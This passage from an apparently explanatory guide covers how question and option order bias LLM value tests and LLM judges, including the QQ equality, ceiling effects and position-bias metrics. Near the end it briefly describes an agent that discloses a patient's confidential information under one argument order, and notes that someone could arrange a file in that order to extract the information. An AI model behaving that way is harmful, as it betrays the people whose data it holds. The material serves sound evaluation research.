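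In the same sessions, the models then made a judgment closer to ethics. They read that someone had called a man who performed surgery more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had done the same, and rated how intelligent, accurate, fair and just the statement was. The order of the earlier probability questions barely affected these ratings. For Claude this is almost uninformative, because its average rating was 1.01 on a scale that starts at 1. The rating had almost no room to fall, and Claude condemned the statement so strongly that a modest upward influence would not show either.

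### The QQ equality

A tester who asks two yes-or-no questions in both orders can also check whether the share of respondents who answer yes to only one of them stays the same. In 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. When asked about Clinton first, 50% said he was honest, compared with 57% when asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68% when first and 60% when second. Yet the share who called only one of the two men honest was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%.

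This regularity is the QQ (quantum question) equality. If A and B are the two questions, it states that

P(answers differ, A first) − P(answers differ, B first) = 0.

The equality follows from the kind of quantum probability model of judgment that fitted the jury experiment described earlier, and it holds approximately in 72 sets of human data. Order can still affect judgments, as the poll shows, but the equality limits the form the effect can take.

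Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that an ordinary, non-quantum mechanism can also satisfy the QQ equality. For example, a model might say "yes" to A 80% of the time and to B 40% of the time when asked each alone. When asked a second question, it repeats its first answer half the time and otherwise answers as if asked that question alone. Its rate of "yes" to B rises from 40% to 60% when B comes second, and its rate for A falls from 80% to 60% when A comes second. The two answers differ in 28% of cases in either order, so the equality holds exactly.

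Kang applied the check to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with 18 pairs of questions drawn mostly from old opinion surveys. Kang read the probabilities the model gave to the two answer labels instead of sampling answers. Kang then entered each possible first answer into the conversation in turn and read the probabilities for the second question. Weighting these second-answer probabilities by the probability of each first answer gives the full set of results without repeated runs. With a tolerance of two percentage points, 13 pairs violated the equality and five satisfied it.

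Those verdicts mean little, because the model was nearly certain of its answers to almost every pair. Kang calls a pair saturated when the model gives one answer a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured. Seventeen of the 18 pairs were saturated, as were seven of eight when the model answered as a survey respondent from the year of the original poll. When the model is that certain, the chance that the two answers differ is close to 0 or 1 in each order. Testing the equality then shows little more than whether a fixed answer flipped between orders.

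One saturated pair satisfied the equality even though changing the question order shifted the "yes" rate on both questions by 39 points. With B first, the model always answered "no" to both. With A first, it answered "yes" to both in 39% of cases and "no" to both in the rest. The two answers never differed in either order, so the check could not detect the order effect. In another pair, the difference was −0.56 with one assignment of labels and +0.92 with the labels swapped, so the pooled figure of +0.18 does not represent either result.

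Most tests of values therefore do not need the equality. Comparing the "yes" rates in the two orders already shows whether an order effect exists, and satisfying the equality does not identify the effect's cause. Kang's screening for saturation is more widely useful. So is entering both possible first answers, which shows what a rare first answer would have led to, but this method needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

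### Easy questions hide the bias

Saturated answers are one case of a ceiling effect, in which a measure is too close to its limit to show a change. Test questions with an obvious answer have the same problem. In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino gave five models tasks of varying difficulty and put the better option first, then second. In the easiest task, the prompt included a passage containing the answer. In another, models chose the better of two long answers that people had already compared. In the last, models picked which of two Reddit replies had changed the mind of the person it was written to. The table shows how often two of the models chose the better option.

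| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, better option first / second | Gemma 3 12B, better option first / second |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stated in the passage | 94% / 85% | 92% / 91% |
| Better of two long answers | 84% / 37% | 74% / 56% |
| More persuasive reply | 41% / 76% | 30% / 82% |

Gemma's order effect was about one percentage point on the first task but 52 points, in the opposite direction, on persuasive replies. Testing only the first task would have missed the larger effect. On the persuasive replies, all five models leaned toward the second one. Labruna and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from online debates that the stronger argument tends to come later, as a rebuttal. The prompt left out the post the replies answered, which made the choice harder, and the models are small or several generations old. The pattern still matches what Huang's equation predicts for a model without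 a firm stance.

A test needs dilemmas on which the agent is close to undecided, because order matters most there. A pilot can find them, but it has to present the options in both orders. With only one order, an agent that always takes the first option looks completely decided, and the tester would discard the dilemmas the test needs. A test made up only of close calls exaggerates how often order will matter in ordinary work. The tester can correct for this by estimating what share of the agent's real decisions are that close.

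### The model that grades the answers

When an agent answers in its own words or takes actions, its response has to be interpreted, and with thousands of runs another model usually does this. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues helped establish this practice in 2023. Because they knew that model judges favored certain positions, they had the judge compare each pair in both orders and counted a tie when the winners differed. This rule gives a usable score, but the ties include both pairs the judge rates as equally good and pairs it decides by position.

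*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposed reporting three measures instead, and applied them to 15 judges. Repetition stability is the share of identical runs that give the most common answer. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same winner in both orders, which is one minus the flip rate. Preference fairness runs from −1, when the judge always picks the first option, to +1, when it always picks the second.

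Their formula for preference fairness looks complicated, but for two options without ties it reduces to a simple difference:

preference fairness = (pairs won by the second position − pairs won by the first) / all pairs.

For model A in the first section, this gives (10 − 30) / 100 = −0.20, with a position consistency of 0.60. Preference fairness thus gives the same information as the first-pick share on a different scale, and a tester also needs consistency for the same reason.

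Repetition stability should also be compared with the score that random choice would produce. Shi and colleagues ran each prompt three times, so a judge that tossed a coin between two options would score 0.75 on average. Most of the capable judges scored above 0.85. GPT-4 scored 0.97 but picked the same winner in both orders only 82% of the time on one benchmark, so its inconsistency between orders was mostly not random.

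A judge that is fair on one task may not be fair on another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's preference fairness was 0.01 on general questions and 0.22 on software documents. Failed judgments can also make a judge look better than it is. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest consistency on the software task, 0.92, but 96% of its judgments there had failed, for reasons such as a wrong output format.

Newer judges have the same problem. When @LechMazur (2026) launched a position-bias benchmark in April, the median model changed its verdict when the order was swapped on 45% of the pairs where it had picked a winner, and GPT-5.4 did so on 66%. The benchmark's repository gives a median flip rate of 41.3% for 36 models on 193 story pairs, and the first-shown story won 64.3% of the time. A judge with both rates would pick whichever story was shown first in both orders on about 35 pairs in 100, and whichever was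 shown second on about six.

Each pair consists of two lightly edited versions of the same story, so these rates are close to the worst case. Shi and colleagues likewise found that consistency rose with the difference in quality between the answers. Newer models also vary widely, as the first section showed with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

Telling the judge to be fair is a poor substitute for testing it in both orders. According to Didenko and colleagues, telling models that the options are in random order does not remove the bias. In one experiment they cite, GPT-4 picked the same slot up to 92% of the time, and only averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt solved the problem. Some instructions may make things worse, as one did with GPT-5.2's ratings of guilt. Testers may also stop swapping the order because the instruction seems to have dealt with the bias.

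In the hereditary-disease test, the judge can read each answer on its own and report whether the agent recommended telling the sister, keeping silent or asking the doctor. Each answer should go to the judge in a fresh context, since Temkit found that earlier judgments affect later ones. The tester should shuffle the order of the three categories, hide from the judge which version of the prompt produced the answer, and check a sample of the judgments by hand.

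### When to average and when to report the spread

Averaging over orders is appropriate when the question is about a general tendency. A researcher comparing two models wants position effects to cancel out, and so does a company whose agent will make thousands of small decisions on material that arrives in random order. Rankings of models can be steadier than their scores. Didenko and colleagues tested twenty models and found that their ranking on two value scales stayed largely the same across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, although the scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale. This supports the claim that one model is more traditional than another, but gives little support to the claim that a model takes the traditional side 70% of the time.

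For decisions that are hard to undo, an agent's result under the worst order matters more than its average, because a deployed agent sees each case in only one order. Suppose one agent keeps the patient's information confidential in 90% of runs under each of the four argument orders, while another does so in 100% of runs under three orders and 60% under the fourth. Both average 90%. If the clinic's software always produces the fourth order, the second agent will disclose the information in 40% of cases. The same will happen if someone who wants the information arranges the file in that order.

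The worst result across orders is partly luck, however. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of keeping a secret in each run, whatever the order, and is tested 20 times in each of the 24 argument orders. There is about a 65% chance that in at least one order it will keep the secret in 75% or fewer of the runs. Before reporting a worst case, the tester should run that order again and use only the new results.

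The spread should also include the orders the agent will encounter in use. If its memory software always lists notes from oldest to newest, the tester should report the result for that order separately and repeat the test when the software changes. For the hereditary disease example, a complete result with invented numbers might read: "The agent recommended silence in 70% of runs on average, with 55%, 68%, 72% and 85% under the four argument orders. The clinic's software uses the order that gave 55%."
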